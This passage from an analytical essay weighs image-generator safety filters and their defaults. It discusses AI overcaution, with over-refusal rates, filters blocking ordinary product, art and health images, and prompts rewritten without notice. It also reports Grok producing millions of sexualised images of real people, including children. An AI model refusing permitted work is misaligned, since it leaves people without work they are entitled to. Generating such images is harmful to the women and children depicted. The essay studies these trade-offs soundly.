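A refusal does the most damage to a single request, though the user at least knows about it. How much it matters depends on the user's alternatives. Someone who wanted a funny birthday card loses a minute. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear trade says they used Google's generator to reduce the need for physical photoshoots, until the filter began blocking ordinary product pictures. A block costs that business roughly as much as a photoshoot.

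Rewriting a prompt serves users better than refusing it when the changed detail didn't matter to them, but it can serve them worse when the detail did matter and they don't notice the change, as with the history teacher's soldiers.

With negative guidance, the number of people affected matters more than the damage to each. In the example of 10,000 requests, the developer interface refused 18.5% of the harmless ones, while a fixed negative prompt would alter all of them. Assuming it stopped as much harm, the negative prompt would be the better choice only if the average damage to a picture were less than 18.5% of the harm done by a refusal. That might well be true of borderline requests. But if a filter wrongly refuses only 0.5% of ordinary traffic, the average damage has to stay below 0.5% of the harm done by a refusal, which is unlikely with a fixed negative prompt. Methods that change a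 picture only when they detect unwanted content are much more likely to stay below that limit.

Partly suppressing harmful content is also more useful for some harms than for others. A battlefield image with half the blood removed may be acceptable in a school textbook, but a partly suppressed nude image of a real woman still humiliates her.

### Where 2026 products set the line

Large providers let developers adjust how strictly images are filtered, within limits. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes two moderation levels. The default, "auto", is meant to limit some content that may be unsuitable for children, and "low" filters less. Neither switches off the content policy. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lets customers of its Imagen generator choose a filter level and disable pictures of people or faces. *Gemini.Types.Generation.Image*, part of the documentation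 for the independent software library gemini_ex, lists filter levels from "block most" to "block none", with separate settings for adults only, all ages and no recognisable people. Some changes need human approval, since Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* tells customers to ask their account team for the ability to modify a threshold. Customers who want to use their own safeguards can ask Stability AI to disable its default ones.

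Giving developers more freedom than the public makes sense. A company that makes anatomy software knows who its users are and can take responsibility for them, while a consumer app has to serve nurses and twelve-year-olds through the same text box. The DALL-E 3 results fit this pattern, but it doesn't always hold. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the API for GPT Image 2, on the "low" setting, refused requests that ChatGPT always accepted. One complaint isn't enough to show which product is stricter overall.

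Rules about minors are tighter and less adjustable. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* forbids developers to sexualise anyone under 18 and tells them to plan for such misuse from the start, even if their product isn't aimed at children. OpenAI runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, and its video model, Sora 2, has strict moderation thresholds for content with minors. Google Cloud has a separate error code for pictures of children blocked because of a customer's settings or lack of approval.

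OpenAI treats biology with similar caution. A bioweapons expert judged that a few pictures from Images 2.0, such as infographics, might be accurate enough to help a novice make something dangerous. OpenAI then applied a special policy to every input and output. It kept the policy for its next model, Images 2.5, even though that model stayed below the company's own threshold for high biological risk. Under the formula, a large enough harm justifies a strict check even when a miss is unlikely.

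Word lists are still used alongside these newer checks. A safety overview from OpenAI (2025) includes both blocklists and reasoning models among the company's guardrails. For Images 2.0 and 2.5, the company reports changing its evaluations to focus less on whether content matches a forbidden category and more on the real risk of a harmful result. That should favour harmless pictures on sensitive subjects, but this can't be checked without a refusal rate for harmless requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) mentions work on reducing false positives and negatives in its automated evaluations, but gives neither rate.

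Users who think a refusal was wrong have weak remedies. OpenAI's error message gives a contact address, and Stability AI asks users to send the prompt and details through its support portal. It uses these reports to improve its filter, which may help later users but doesn't give the person who reported the problem their image. Stability AI doesn't charge for images that it blurs by mistake.

Users may not get a useful explanation when a request is blocked. OpenAI can tell developers whether the problem was in the input or the output and what category it fell under, such as violence or harassment, but it advises most developers to show end users a generic message. Google's codes are more specific than its error messages. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, mkcoder reported a refusal for a close-up of a determined man called John Smith, with short brown hair and a sharp suit, on a setting meant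 to block only high-risk content. The message mentioned a violation of usage guidelines and gave the code 29310472, which Google Cloud lists as meaning a celebrity in the prompt. With that information, the user could have removed the name.

### The case for strict defaults

People who favour strict defaults focus on who is harmed. A woman shown in a fake nude never used the generator, can't change its settings, and can't call the picture back once other people have copied it. A user whose request the service wrongly refuses can reword it, complain or open another program. NCOSE (2024), a US campaign group against sexual exploitation, wrote to OpenAI that the repercussions for victims "will last their lifetimes". On that view, preventing one such picture is well worth 33 wrongful refusals, and some would reject any such ratio because they think a victim's rights shouldn't be traded against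 other people's convenience.

A strict default also leaves the task of requesting a change to those best able to do it, such as a medical publisher that can explain why it needs a looser setting. A child whose classmates have her photograph can't ask for a stricter one. There is no legitimate demand for sexual images of children to weigh against the harm, so the only real drawback of strictness there is that it also blocks harmless requests that resemble requests for such images.

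The best evidence for this side comes from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how users turned ordinary photos from the internet into sexualised images of real people. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. X, the social network where Grok posted them, restricted the feature on 14 January 2026.

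The estimate is an extrapolation. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) explains that the researchers sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly and classified them with the help of AI. The figure for children therefore corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, which is enough for a rough estimate if the classification was accurate. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear. Some of those pictures were surely harmless, but even if nine out of ten of the 3 million were, 300,000 would remain.

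Governments and victims have responded by demanding compulsory safeguards. In July 2026, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent protections into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In September, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

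The Grok case shows the harm that too little protection can do. It is weaker evidence for choosing the strictest setting over a moderate one, because the first safeguard adds much more safety per wrongful refusal than the next. The case also involved edited photographs of women, where the strongest safeguard is to recognise a real person in the upload, and refusing prompts for nude sculptures would not have protected any of them.

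### The case for permissive defaults

Those who favour permissive defaults reply that harm comes from what someone does with a picture, and to whom, while filters mostly react to its subject. The same subject can be used for abuse, art or teaching, and a filter that can't distinguish these uses most restricts people whose work involves bodies, violence or politics. In audits, wrongful refusals cluster around art, health and minorities, so they repeatedly burden the same people rather than briefly inconveniencing users at random.

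Companies may also be poor judges of the harm over-blocking does. A harmful picture can lead to headlines and lawsuits, but nobody sues when a filter blocks a breastfeeding leaflet. In *False Positive in Image Safety Filters*, an artist describes being unable to combine family portraits with photographs of a river estuary, and could do little about it except post on a forum. A company that responds mainly to scandals will keep adding restrictions, even when each one does more harm than good.

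A broader argument, based on free speech, is that when a few companies make billions of pictures a week, their defaults influence what people can easily say in images. A political cartoonist needs to draw real leaders, and a history teacher needs to show atrocities. Both can do so with a pencil or a photo editor, and the law deals afterwards with people who use those tools to defame or harass.

OpenAI loosened its image rules in 2025. The Decoder reports that Joanne Jang of OpenAI presented the change as a natural development in the company's thinking. The Decoder suspects other motives too, including political pressure to be "less woke" and competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 had almost no restrictions on images. Competition can therefore make a company more permissive, just as scandals make it stricter, and neither pressure has much to do with how much harm comes from blocking too much or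 too little.

Another argument for permissive defaults is that a determined abuser can download an open model and remove its safeguards. A strict service may only send that person elsewhere, while the teacher, who won't install anything, goes without. If so, the calculation overstates the harm that each refusal prevents. But downloadable models had existed for more than three years when people began using Grok to undress strangers in photos. If the estimate is even roughly right, making abuse easy and public greatly increased it, so a refusal that only adds some effort can still prevent a lot of harm.

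The best examples for and against blocking involve different kinds of picture: an undressed photograph of a classmate, which has no artistic defence, and a nude sculpture, which has no victim. A threshold for "sexual content" treats them alike, whereas a check for identifiable people and children could block the photograph and still allow the sculpture. Such a check would make its own mistakes, as with John Smith, and it wouldn't settle the argument about politicians, because a satirical picture of a president and a fabricated one meant to deceive voters both require the president's face.
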